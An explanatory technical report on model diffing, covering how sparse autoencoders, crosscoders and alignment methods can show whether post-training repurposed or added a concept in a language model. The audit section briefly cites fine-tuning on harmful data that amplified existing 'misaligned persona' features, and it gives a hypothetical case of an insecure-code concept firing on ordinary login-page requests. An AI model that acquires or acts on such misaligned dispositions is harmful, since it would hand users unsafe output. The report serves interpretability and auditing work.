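# How to tell whether post-training has repurposed a concept or added a new one

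## What it means for post-training to repurpose a concept

In post-training, developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. They first create the text predictor, called the base model, through pretraining, which adjusts a large language model's parameters to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The base model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), on judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training) or on tasks that earn a reward when the model succeeds (reinforcement learning). The resulting post-trained model is the same network with different parameter values.

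Given a request for bomb-making instructions, a base model continues the text, perhaps with instructions or a list of further requests, while a post-trained model usually declines. Post-training may have given the model a new internal concept, something like "a request to refuse", that the base model lacks. Or it may have repurposed an old concept without adding any. The base model had seen plenty of text about danger, crime and polite apology, and probably had concepts for all of them. After post-training, one of those concepts may activate on user requests that didn't activate it before. The refusals could be identical in both cases, so distinguishing the two cases requires examining the model's internals.

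There are some reasons to expect post-training to reuse existing concepts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, note that fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than pretraining, so its effects are probably limited in scope. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, cite behavioural evidence that earlier researchers obtained a competitive assistant by fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, which suggests that the training taught a format more than abilities. Neither argument is decisive. Galichin and colleagues report that some studies find concepts that appear only after fine-tuning, such as those for tool use and apologies, while others find that fine-tuned models rely on concepts the base model already had.

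### Activations, directions and latents

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. This list is the token's activation, a vector h whose dimension d is often in the thousands. Much of the work in this field uses activations from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds its output to.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. For example, the word "bank" can express two concepts, a financial institution or the side of a river. A model may also have concepts that people have no name for. Researchers commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each concept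 has a fixed vector φ, and its dot product with the activation vector h (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as only a useful approximation, since researchers have found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. Methods that look for single directions will describe such concepts badly.

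Crowding is another complication. Models appear to hold many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual tool for pulling them apart is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

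Each dictionary entry is a latent. The number fᵢ is how strongly latent i fires on this token, and it is zero for nearly all latents. The vector wᵢ is the latent's decoder vector, which *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines as what the latent adds to the reconstruction per unit of activation. The term b is a constant. Training pushes the SAE towards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents each, of which 100 could fire on any one token.

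A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation of only three numbers, (3.1, 5.2, 1.5), let b be zero, and suppose two latents are active. Latent A fires on talk of danger and has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Latent B fires on requests and has the decoder vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). If A fires at strength 5 and B at strength 2, the reconstruction is

5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 5.2, 1.6).

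The leftover, (0.1, 0, −0.1), is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture. The two decoder vectors overlap. Their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is 0.48, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Because of this overlap, projecting the reconstruction on A's direction gives 5.96 instead of 5, and the extra 0.96 comes from B. The SAE's encoder has to correct for this mixing.

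A latent is only the researcher's estimate of a concept. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same. A latent can also miss cases it should cover. For example, a latent for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" fires instead. So when a latent looks different in two models, the difference may come from the models or from the SAE's dictionary.

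Researchers test what a direction does by steering with it. They add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it generates text, replacing h with h + αv, and observe how the output changes. If adding the danger direction makes a model refuse a request for a soup recipe, that direction has some influence on refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that a successful intervention is evidence of causal influence but does not explain the mechanism, since the added vector may disturb several concepts at once.

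Model diffing means comparing the internals of two models to find what training changed. One tool for it is the crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once. Each latent has a single activation strength but two decoder vectors, one per model. If the base model's vector has shrunk to zero, the latent looks exclusive to the post-trained model, though this can be misleading.

### Three parts of a concept's role

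Post-training can change a concept in some respects but not others, so the question of whether the concept is "the same" afterward is too coarse. A concept's role has at least three parts.

One part is the firing pattern, which is the set of inputs that activate the latent and how strongly they do so. Latent A might fire on passages about explosives, warnings on medicine bottles and news of industrial accidents. Researchers find the pattern by running many texts through the model and reading the ones that activate the latent most strongly. They usually name latents this way too, so a label like "danger" summarises how the latent fired in one model on one collection of texts.

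Post-training can also change which concepts have decoder vectors that point in a similar direction to a given concept's, and which concepts fire alongside it. For example, the danger latent might often fire with latents for chemistry and news reports in a base model, but with latents for a user's question and an apology in an assistant.

A concept's readout is how later layers use it, and so how it affects the output. The danger latent might raise the probability of words such as "warning" and "injured" in the base model, but of "I can't help with that" in the assistant. Post-training changes the later layers too, so a readout can change even when the latent fires on the same inputs at the same strength. Barez and colleagues define a feature, their word for a model's representation of a concept, as something whose activation both predicts the concept's presence and matters causally for the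 model's behaviour. Comparing only when and how strongly a latent fires does not test the causal condition.

### Five outcomes

With those parts in hand, there are five things that post-training can do to a concept.

- Unchanged: both models represent the concept, it fires on the same kind of input about as often and as strongly, and it has the same effect.
- Amplified: both models represent it, and in the post-trained model it fires more often or more strongly, but on the same kind of input and with the same effect. (Weaker or rarer firing is the same outcome with the sign reversed.)
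- Repurposed: both models represent it, but its firing pattern has moved to a different kind of input, or its readout has changed, or both.
- Added: the post-trained model represents it and the base model does not.
- Lost: the base model represents it and the post-trained model does not.

These definitions deliberately exclude changes in which latents fire together. If the danger latent now fires alongside the apology latent, at least one of them has a new firing pattern, but it need not be the danger latent. A change in co-firing does not by itself amount to repurposing, but it is a reason to examine firing and readout more closely.

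The toy SAE shows the difference between a repurposed concept and an added one. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. In the base model, latent A does not fire and B fires at 2, so the activation is (0, 1.2, 1.6). In the post-trained model, A also fires at 5 on the same request, so the activation is (3.0, 5.2, 1.6). Both decoder vectors are unchanged, but A now fires on a new kind of input, so it has been repurposed. Now suppose the post-trained activation is (3.2, −1.2, 1.6) instead. No mixture of A and B can produce it, because firing strengths are never negative and neither decoder vector has a negative second number. The activation requires another direction, which may be an added concept. But the base model may already have used that direction on other inputs, and the dictionary may have missed it.

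Published work defines these categories differently. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) follows one fixed SAE through training and counts a latent as amplified when its mean activation over a set of examples rises. Suppose a latent fires at strength 2 on one of ten prompts, for a mean of 0.2. The mean rises to 0.6 if the latent fires at 6 on that same prompt, which is amplification in the sense used here. It also rises to 0.6 if the latent fires at 2 on the old prompt and on two prompts of an entirely different kind, which is repurposing. The paper separately tracks the firing rate, which distinguishes these two cases (10% against 30%). But the firing rate doesn't show whether the extra prompts are of a new kind or more of the old, and finding that out requires examining the prompts.

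The meaning of "repurposed" also varies. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) study language models adapted to take images, and test for repurposing by measuring how far a latent's decoder vector has turned. They read a large turn as consistent with the model having reassigned the latent to new visual content. They also check whether the latent responds to images and what happens when they remove it. These checks are sensible because a turn alone is weak evidence. If the later layers have adjusted to the new direction, the concept may fire on the same inputs and have the same effect as before, in which case it counts as unchanged in this report. Barez and colleagues warn that directions rotate during fine-tuning, and that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a concept that fine-tuning introduced from one that the model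 merely represents differently.

Lost concepts have had less attention. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that supervised fine-tuning for reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses base-only ones, and offers this as an explanation of why such models get worse at other things. A suppressed concept may not be lost, though, because one that is inactive on every prompt in a test set might still respond to some other prompt, or to steering. Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that the apparent absence of a feature from the original model does not show that the model lacks representations that could steer it towards the same behaviour. Showing that a concept was added or lost therefore takes a wider search than showing the other outcomes, because it requires showing that the concept is absent from one of the two models.

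### The comparison with changes in word meaning

Linguists have a similar problem with semantic change, which is change in a word's meaning over time. Since about 2009, computational linguists have measured it with vectors, assuming that a word's meaning is reflected in the words that appear near it. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, took texts from two centuries in four languages and divided them by decade. For each decade, they learned a vector for every word from the other words that occur within four words of it, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. They could then estimate how much a word's meaning had changed by comparing its vectors from two decades.

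The stock example of a word changing meaning is "gay", which moved away from words like "happy" and "showy" and towards "homosexual" and "lesbian", beginning around 1950. "Cell" came to mean a mobile phone but kept its older meanings of a prison room and a unit of living tissue. Hamilton and colleagues draw the same contrast in their list of test words, where "gay" and "broadcast" (once the scattering of seed) shifted dramatically, while "record" and "call" acquired new meanings and may have kept the old ones. A repurposed concept can likewise lose its old inputs, or keep them and gain new ones.

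Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018) list further types of semantic change that linguists recognise in *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*. A meaning can narrow, as when Old English "mete", food in general, became "meat", or broaden, as when the name of a particular breed became "dog". They also mention that researchers once used raw word frequency as a sign of semantic change, and that this works poorly because a meaning can shift with little change in frequency. Mean activation has the same weakness, because a latent's average will stay flat if it stops responding to one kind of input and starts responding to another that is equally common.

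| Study of word meaning | Study of post-training |
|---|---|
| Word | Concept |
| Corpus from one period | One model (base or post-trained) |
| Surrounding words | Inputs on which the concept fires, and concepts that fire with it |
| Same meaning, more frequent use | Amplified concept |
| New sense of an existing word | Repurposed concept |
| New word | Added concept |
| Word that has fallen out of use | Lost concept |

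Researchers can run identical text through a base model and a post-trained one, so any difference in the activations is due to the models. Historical studies of word meaning lack this control because people in different periods wrote about different topics. Hamilton and colleagues found that "male" ranked among the words with the largest displacement between the 1900s and the 1990s, although its meaning had not changed; people had begun to use it in discussions of gender equality. Researchers can also intervene on a concept in a model, which has no equivalent for a word in an archive.

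The comparison fails because a latent has nothing like a spelling to identify it across models. A word mostly keeps its spelling, so "gay" in 1900 and "gay" in 1990 are recognizably the same word, and the only open question is what it meant. Vectors learned separately for two decades come out in arbitrarily rotated coordinate systems, so Hamilton and colleagues have to rotate one set onto the other before comparing them. They can do this because they know which vector belongs to which word in both decades. If two researchers train separate SAEs on two models, latent 4,812 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 4,812 in the other. Barez and colleagues write that a feature found at one stage of training has "no automatic counterpart" at another.

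Researchers can set up the dictionaries so that the same position refers to the same latent in both models, for example by applying one dictionary to both or by starting the second dictionary from a copy of the first. Batra and colleagues start from a copy. They acknowledge that comparing latents by position assumes that each copied latent kept its identity through further training, and they check this assumption by matching latents across the full dictionaries.

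Linguists can use spelling to tell a new sense from a new word before they measure anything. Researchers studying models have to work out whether a latent in the post-trained model is the same concept as one in the base model, and if they get this wrong, they will also be wrong about what post-training did. If they fail to recognise the base model's danger latent in the post-trained model, they will count one repurposed concept as a concept lost and a concept added. If they match two unrelated latents, they will mistake a loss and an addition for a single repurposed concept.

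### Why an audit needs the distinction

People who audit a model before release want to know what training put there, including things nobody thought to test for. Model diffing suits this purpose, and much of the work has focused on finding what is new. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for example, explicitly aims to find "unknown unknowns". It modifies the crosscoder so that its dictionary has separate compartments for each model's exclusive latents and for shared latents, which makes the crosscoder better at isolating the exclusive ones.

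A dangerous change need not involve a latent exclusive to either model. Suppose a base model learned a concept for insecure code in pretraining, and fine-tuning then causes that concept to fire and shape the output whenever a user asks for an ordinary login page. Both models have the concept, so an audit that lists only additions would miss the change. Galichin and colleagues cite work on a similar case, in which models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful data. The "misaligned persona" features responsible were already present in the base model, and fine-tuning amplified them. Galichin and colleagues conclude that monitoring how existing features shift may explain more than searching for new ones.

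An auditor can also make the opposite error, overstating how much post-training created by counting every latent specific to the chat model as an addition. Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder to find such latents, and one of the main limitations they list is that the method cannot distinguish truly novel latents from existing ones whose activation patterns have merely shifted.

Whether a concept was repurposed or added also affects what the auditor does next. Deleting an added concept should leave the base model's abilities largely intact, but deleting a repurposed one may damage the abilities it already supported. For example, a model that loses its danger concept might stop refusing harmful requests and also stop recognising warning labels. The auditor also has to be careful with old names for latents. If someone named a latent based on the texts that activated it in the base model,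 and post-training then gave it a different role, the old name will make it look harmless.

Looking for repurposed concepts takes more work than looking for added ones. A search for added concepts can begin with the latents that appear in only one model, which may be a small fraction of the dictionary. But any shared latent could have been repurposed, so the auditor has to compare where each one fires and what it causes in both models.

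## Making the two models comparable

To find out whether post-training has repurposed a concept, a researcher has to observe that concept in both models under the same conditions. This requires choosing what text to give the models and where to take the activations, and then matching concepts between the models. A bad choice at any of these steps can create apparent changes or hide real ones.

### Texts, layers and tokens

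Both models should process the same text, even though web pages are more typical input for the base model and conversations for the post-trained one. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on base models processing web text and recorded the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model, with conversations as the input for both, added another 2–3%. Someone who changed the text and the model together would have attributed the whole increase to post-training, when most of it came from the text.

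The test texts should include both web pages and user requests, because a repurposed concept can look unchanged on web pages if its new inputs are all user requests. Both models should also be run on the same fixed set of answers. If each model generates its own, their inputs differ from the first word where the answers differ.

Post-training often changes late layers the most, but a dictionary from the base model can work worst there, which is a reason not to study late layers alone. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that the largest change in any latent's mean activation was more than four times as big at layer 27 of 28 as at layer 6. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. SAEs from the base version worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the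 deepest layer. Galichin and colleagues took three layers per model, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth, which seems a sensible minimum. Studying a single layer can also make an old concept look new. If post-training causes a model to compute the concept two layers earlier than before, it will look new at the earlier layer.

Many studies record activations only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. This takes little compute and suits concepts that shape the whole reply, such as refusal, but it misses concepts that fire in the middle of a prompt or only during the answer. The firing rate also becomes a share of prompts instead of a share of tokens. A comparison that covers all tokens has to leave out the few with extremely large activations, typically at the start of a text. A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned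 language models?*, found that these were under 1% of tokens but made some of its measurements numerically unstable.

Chat templates make the two models harder to compare. A post-trained model receives conversations with special markers that show where each turn begins and ends, while a base model usually has no template. In their study of refusal, Galichin and colleagues gave the base model the instruction followed by a line break and took its activation at the line break. For the chat model, they took the activation at the last token of its template. This is reasonable because both positions come just before the answer starts, but the activations come from different tokens after different text, so some of the difference between them may be due to formatting.

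Three runs would separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat template: the base model on the plain format, the post-trained model on the same plain format, and the post-trained model with its template. Comparing the two plain runs shows the effect of post-training with the tokens held fixed, and comparing the post-trained model's two runs shows what the template adds. The templated run is worth keeping because a concept that fires only with the template is still a product of post-training, which gave the template's markers their meaning. Running the base model with the template too would make all the tokens identical, but the model may respond arbitrarily to markers it never trained on. Some base models have also seen more conversation than others. Galichin and colleagues found that SAEs from Qwen2.5 base models lost almost nothing on chat data and chat models, which they attribute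 to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining.

### Rotating one space onto the other

Two sets of vectors learned separately, one per decade or one per model, usually differ by an arbitrary rotation, because rotating a whole set doesn't change the cosine similarities within it. Hamilton and colleagues remove this difference with orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that brings one set as close as possible to the other.

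Let X be a matrix with one row per item in the base space, and Y a matrix with the same items, in the same order, in the other space. For words, the items are the vocabulary that two decades share. For models, they can be the tokens of a text that both models read. The method looks for the matrix R that solves

minimise ‖YR − X‖² subject to RᵀR = I,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The condition on R permits rotations and reflections but no stretching, so all lengths and angles within Y survive. Expanding the square gives ‖Y‖² + ‖X‖² − 2 tr(RᵀYᵀX), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R is the one that makes tr(RᵀYᵀX) as large as possible. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, so let YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, with Σ as the stretch. The trace is largest when R cancels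 out the two rotations, which gives

R = UVᵀ.

Wang (2025), in *AETAS*, uses this formula to follow words such as "justice" through London court records from 1674 to 1913.

Two dimensions are enough to show it at work. Say that the danger concept is at (1, 0) and the request concept at (0, 1) in the base space, while in the other space they are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Then

X = [1 0; 0 1], Y = [0 1; −1 0], YᵀX = [0 −1; 1 0],

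with semicolons between rows. YᵀX is already a pure quarter turn with no stretch, so R = YᵀX, and multiplying out gives YR = X exactly. After alignment neither concept has moved. That is the right answer if the quarter turn was only a difference in coordinates.

Now suppose that the request concept has also really turned by 30° relative to danger. An ideal alignment would undo the quarter turn, leaving danger where it was and request 30° from its old position. But minimising squared distance leaves both concepts 15° from where they started, so request appears to have turned only half as far as it did, and danger, which is stable, appears to have turned too. With three stable concepts and one that turned by 30°, all of equal length, the stable ones appear to turn by about 7° and the other by about 23°.

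With thousands of stable concepts this error becomes small. It is a more serious problem when many concepts rotate together, because Procrustes then removes the shared rotation completely. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that fine-tuning tends to rotate the singular vectors of a model's weight matrices and leave the singular values unchanged. Activations may not behave the same way as weights, but the finding makes it plausible that some of what post-training does is a rotation. If the later layers have rotated to match, the concepts have the same effects as before, but if they haven't, the alignment has removed a real change in how those layers read the concepts.

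Procrustes can also give too many alarms. The distance left over after Procrustes alignment ignores rotations by construction. Yet in a test of slightly modified language models in *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) found that it signalled drift in 38.7% of the cases that Raju classed as stable, compared with 6.5% for Raju's own measure. A case counted as stable if the model's accuracy fell by less than 1%. A model can change internally without losing accuracy, so some of these alarms may have been correct. Still, small differences across many dimensions add up in the leftover distance, so an auditor can't treat all of it as conceptual change.

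One remedy is to fit the rotation only on items that probably haven't changed. Wang tried this with the 1,000 words that had drifted least, and the resulting ranking of words by drift correlated at 0.83 with the original one. Choosing those words required an initial alignment, so Wang treats the result only as a robustness check. For models, one could fit the rotation on ordinary web text, where post-training is less likely to have changed anything, and then apply it to conversations. This is only a proposal, and it assumes that post-training didn't change how the model represents web text.

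The map between the two models can also be more flexible than a rotation. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses learned affine maps to carry interpretable directions from one language model's activation space to another's. Affine maps can stretch and shift a space as well as rotate it, and they can link models of different sizes. But every extra degree of freedom that improves the fit also gives the map another way to hide a real change, so the most restrictive map that works is better for measuring change.

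### Learning one space from the start

*Time-Out* (Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues, 2019) presents Temporal Referencing, a method that needs no alignment. It combines the texts from all periods into one collection and learns one set of vectors. Before training, it tags each word under study with its decade, so "computer" in a text from the 1920s becomes "computer₁₉₂₀". The tag is used only when learning the word's own vector, and "computer" stays untagged when it appears in the surroundings of another word. Each word under study therefore gets a separate vector for each decade, and these vectors are directly comparable because they are all learned from the same surrounding words. The method assumes that the surrounding words, taken together, have kept their meanings.

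To find out how much noise alignment causes, Dubossarsky and colleagues measured average change in American texts from 1920 to 1970, then measured it again after shuffling the texts across decades. Shuffling spreads any real change evenly over all periods, so whatever change a method still finds is noise. Subtracting the shuffled result from the real one gives the change that noise doesn't explain, which was 0.059 for Temporal Referencing and 0.033 for aligned vectors. Most of Temporal Referencing's advantage seems to come from avoiding alignment, rather than from the extra data it gets by pooling the texts. With vectors made of raw word-association scores, which need no alignment, pooling gave a much smaller gain (0.033 against 0.028).

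Dubossarsky and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, in which they gave some words an artificial new sense and made others more frequent without changing their meaning. Temporal Referencing sorted 70% of the words correctly into changed and stable, compared with 59% for alignment. Nearly all of the advantage was on the stable words, where Temporal Referencing scored 57% and alignment 37%. A method counted a word as stable if its biggest jump came at one of two positions out of six, so alignment did hardly better on these words than guessing, which would have scored about 33%. On a hand-made list of 13 changed and 19 stable words, the average distance was 50% larger for changed words than for stable ones with Temporal Referencing, and 38% larger with alignment. The list is short, and the researchers call this result indicative.

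The result on stable words matters most for an audit, because most concepts in a post-trained model are probably unchanged. A method that reports change in a large share of them would make the few interesting cases hard to find.

Temporal Referencing can't be applied unchanged to a pair of models, because activations aren't labelled with concepts the way texts are divided into words. A fairly direct adaptation would run one SAE on both models, give the latent being studied separate tags for the base and post-trained model, and learn its two vectors from the untagged latents that fire alongside it. This is also only a proposal, and it would have all the SAE's faults. Other ways of learning one space for both models have become popular, including crosscoders and the pooled dictionaries described below.

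### Freezing the base model's dictionary

The simplest way to compare concepts across the two models is to train an SAE on the base model and apply it unchanged to both, so that no matching step is needed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses frozen SAEs this way to study Gemma 3 1B IT before and after further fine-tuning on four tasks. The paper argues that because the SAE stays fixed, any change in its output "reflects a genuine representational shift rather than adaptation of the SAE itself". Gemma 3 1B IT had already been instruction-tuned, however, so the results are little evidence about how a pure text predictor becomes an assistant.

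If a latent fires differently on the two models under the same SAE, the activations must have changed. The concept that the latent stands for may not have changed, though, because the SAE may simply work badly on the new activations.

In early tests, how well SAEs transferred varied widely between models. The student project mentioned above built on a finding that base-model SAEs usually worked on chat models, except for a version of Gemma-2b. It tested two further fine-tunes, a Mistral-7B trained on mathematics and a Gemma-2b trained on Python code. Explained variance fell only from 0.68 to 0.58 for Mistral, but from 0.97 to −10.27 for Gemma. A negative value is worse than guessing the average activation every time. The Gemma model had been instruction-tuned before the Python training, so it was further from its base.

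Comparing each pair's activations on the same tokens would have predicted both outcomes. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 for the two Mistral models and 0.67 for the two Gemma models. Two pairs can't establish a threshold, but the check takes minutes and is worth doing first. Although reconstruction collapsed for Gemma, about 10% of the sampled latents still fired in much the same pattern as before, with correlations above 0.8, so overall reconstruction is a poor guide to any single latent. Galichin and colleagues later studied six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and found that frozen SAEs lost only 7–8% in total on chat models reading chat data, so Gemma-2b looks like the unusual case.

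A frozen base dictionary has one limitation that good transfer doesn't fix: it has no entry for a concept that the base model lacked. Take the toy dictionary again, with its danger latent A and request latent B. On the request about picking a lock, only B fired in the base model, at strength 2. Suppose post-training adds a concept C with the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), and that C fires at strength 4 on this request. The new activation is

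2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + 4 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (3.2, −1.2, 1.6).

The best approximation using only A and B has A at 0.90 and B at 0.13. The reconstruction error is (2.66, −2.00, 1.50), which accounts for 93% of the activation's squared length. B is firing exactly as before and C is at a right angle to A, but someone who looked only at the latents would wrongly conclude that danger had begun to fire on lock-picking and that the request concept had nearly stopped. The only sign of the added concept is the large reconstruction error.

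A real dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, so a mixture of old latents can often approximate a new direction quite well. This makes the rise in error smaller and harder to spot, and more old latents fire misleadingly. The error can also rise for reasons unrelated to new concepts, such as a shift in the overall size of the activations. A rise in error is therefore a reason to search for added concepts, but a small rise does not rule them out.

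### When matched dictionaries fail to transfer

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows that even a nearly perfect match between two dictionaries can be misleading. McCann trained SAEs on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model with 512-dimensional activations, each trained from a different random starting point. For each latent, McCann then found the most similar decoder vector in the other dictionary. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine of the best matches was 0.91–0.93. Researchers often take figures like these to mean that two models have learned the same concepts.

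McCann then applied the SAE from one copy to the activations of the others. The average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative at every internal layer from the third on. A single Procrustes rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, raised it to 0.85–0.99. Comparing decoder vectors doesn't test whether the SAE's encoder, which determines when a latent fires, works on the other model.

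The close match between decoder vectors may not be reliable evidence. McCann finds that the rotations between copies are indistinguishable from random ones, so the decoder vectors of separately trained SAEs should match only by chance, with best cosines of around 0.2 in 512 dimensions. Instead they match at over 0.9, and McCann doesn't explain why. The SAEs may have shared their initial values and kept much of them through training, which would make the match an artefact. The failure to transfer was measured directly and doesn't depend on why the vectors match.

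The recovery after rotation is also less complete than the explained variance suggests. In a much smaller model that McCann trained on bracket sequences, the SAE reconstructed random noise that had the right mean and covariance, with an explained variance of 0.94–0.98. High explained variance after rotation may therefore show little more than that the main axes of variation line up. Firing patterns are a stricter test. In Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's firing in two copies was below 0.08 before rotation and only 0.25–0.44 after it. These copies had the same architecture and training data, so a difference in a latent's firing after rotation is weak evidence that post-training repurposed it.

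Pythia-70m has only about 70 million parameters, and McCann leaves tests on models of over 10 billion to future work. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers wider evidence from several language and image models. Steering vectors carried between separately trained models by a rotation had 81–92% of the effect of those carried by the best linear map. A rotation therefore approximates the map between such models well, but not exactly.

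A post-trained model is easier to compare with its base model than a model trained from another seed is, because it starts from the base model's weights and its coordinates drift only as far as post-training moves them. The size of the rotation R between the two models, ‖R − I‖, measures this drift. For any rotation, ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R). The trace of a random rotation in many dimensions is close to zero, so ‖R − I‖ is about √(2d), or 32 for Pythia, which is almost exactly what McCann found between seeds. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of a single training run, ‖R − I‖ was 16.8, and a frozen SAE still failed without the rotation (explained variance −0.86, against 0.73 with it). But that comparison covers one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and it spans nearly all of pretraining, far more training than a model usually receives afterwards.

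Direct comparisons of base and chat models suggest much less drift. Galichin and colleagues found that the activations of the two models on the same web text had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on only about 13–17% of tokens. It therefore makes sense to start by comparing a model and its own fine-tune without a rotation. Procrustes is still useful as a check. If a rotation greatly improves the frozen SAE's reconstruction, the changes in individual latents measured without it are suspect. This check has to use text that wasn't used to fit the rotation, since a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters and one in 2,048 dimensions has over two million. If the rotation makes little difference, it's better to leave it out, because all it could do is hide real changes.

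### Training one dictionary on both models

A pooled dictionary is an SAE trained on activations from both models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* pools activations from the base model and 12 later reinforcement learning checkpoints, standardises them with one mean and scale, and trains a 12,288-latent SAE for each layer, in which 32 latents can fire at once. It then freezes the SAEs and runs them on every checkpoint. Each latent keeps the same direction across checkpoints, as with a frozen base dictionary.

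The advantage of a pooled dictionary is that it can include a latent for an added concept. If the toy SAE had been trained on activations from both models, it could have learned C as a third latent that fires only in the post-trained model. Lost concepts could likewise appear as latents that fire only in the base model.

Whether the SAE learns such an entry depends on the mixture. It has a limited number of latents and uses them where they reduce reconstruction error most, so a concept that is rare in the pool may not get one. If all 13 checkpoints contributed equally to the pool in the reinforcement learning study, the base model supplied only a thirteenth of it, and concepts that reinforcement learning quickly removed would be the easiest to miss. An equal split between the base and final models would be fairer for a simple before-and-after comparison. The SAE in that study also left about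 52% of the variance unexplained, so it could easily have missed a concept.

Pooling can produce false additions too. If a concept's direction turns during post-training, the SAE may learn one latent for the old direction and another for the new one. The first latent then goes silent and the second appears, which looks like one concept being lost and another added. A frozen base dictionary tends to make the opposite error, describing added concepts as changes in old ones, so it's useful to run both. If both show that an old latent has begun to fire on new inputs, repurposing is a reasonable working hypothesis. If the pooled dictionary instead assigns those inputs to a latent that is silent in the base model, the concept may have been added, or its direction may only have turned.

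The table sets out the choices for a base model and its post-trained version.

| Decision | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Identical web text and conversations for both models, with the same answers | Differences in text pass for effects of training |
| Layer | The same layers in both models, at three or more depths | A concept that has moved to another layer looks new or lost |
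| Token position | All tokens except extreme outliers; the last prompt token for concepts that shape the whole reply | The last token alone misses concepts that fire elsewhere |
| Chat template | Plain format for both models, plus a templated run of the post-trained one | Formatting effects pass for changes in concepts |
| Following known concepts | Frozen base SAE, after checking the similarity of activations | Added concepts appear only as error or as false firing of old latents |
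| Looking for added concepts | Pooled SAE with equal shares from each model | A concept that has turned looks like one lost and one added |
| Correcting for different coordinates | Procrustes, mainly as a check; essential for separately trained models | Adds noise and can absorb real change |
| Avoiding alignment altogether | Temporal Referencing, tested on words and only proposed for models | Assumes that the surrounding words or latents are stable |

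## Checking whether an apparently new concept was already there

Researchers often use a crosscoder to look for concepts that post-training added. Each crosscoder latent has a separate decoder vector for each model, so a single latent can represent a concept even if the concept's direction changes during post-training, unlike in a pooled dictionary. Latents whose decoder vector for the base model is close to zero are the candidates for added concepts. Many of these concepts were already in the base model, and checks that take fairly little compute can catch many of these errors.

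### How a crosscoder sorts its latents

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. For each token, the crosscoder reads the activations of both models, hᵇ from the base model and hᶜ from the post-trained one (usually a chat model). From these it computes a single firing strength fᵢ for each latent i. If wᵢᵇ and wᵢᶜ are the latent's decoder vectors in the two models, the reconstructions are, leaving out constant terms,

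ĥᵇ = f₁w₁ᵇ + f₂w₂ᵇ + … and ĥᶜ = f₁w₁ᶜ + f₂w₂ᶜ + …

and training minimises

‖hᵇ − ĥᵇ‖² + ‖hᶜ − ĥᶜ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖wᵢᵇ‖ + ‖wᵢᶜ‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last term, the L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active latent in proportion to what it adds to each model's activation, which keeps most latents inactive. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Adding the two lengths separately produces latents exclusive to one model. If one instead treated the two vectors as a single long vector, with length √(‖wᵇ‖² + ‖wᶜ‖²), shortening an already short base vector would barely reduce the combined length. If the chat vector has length 1, cutting the base vector from 0.1 to zero lowers the combined length by only 0.005. The same cut lowers the separate sum by the full 0.1, so the pressure to shorten a weak base vector stays constant until that vector reaches zero.

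After training, researchers sort the latents by relative decoder norm,

r = ‖wᶜ‖ / (‖wᵇ‖ + ‖wᶜ‖),

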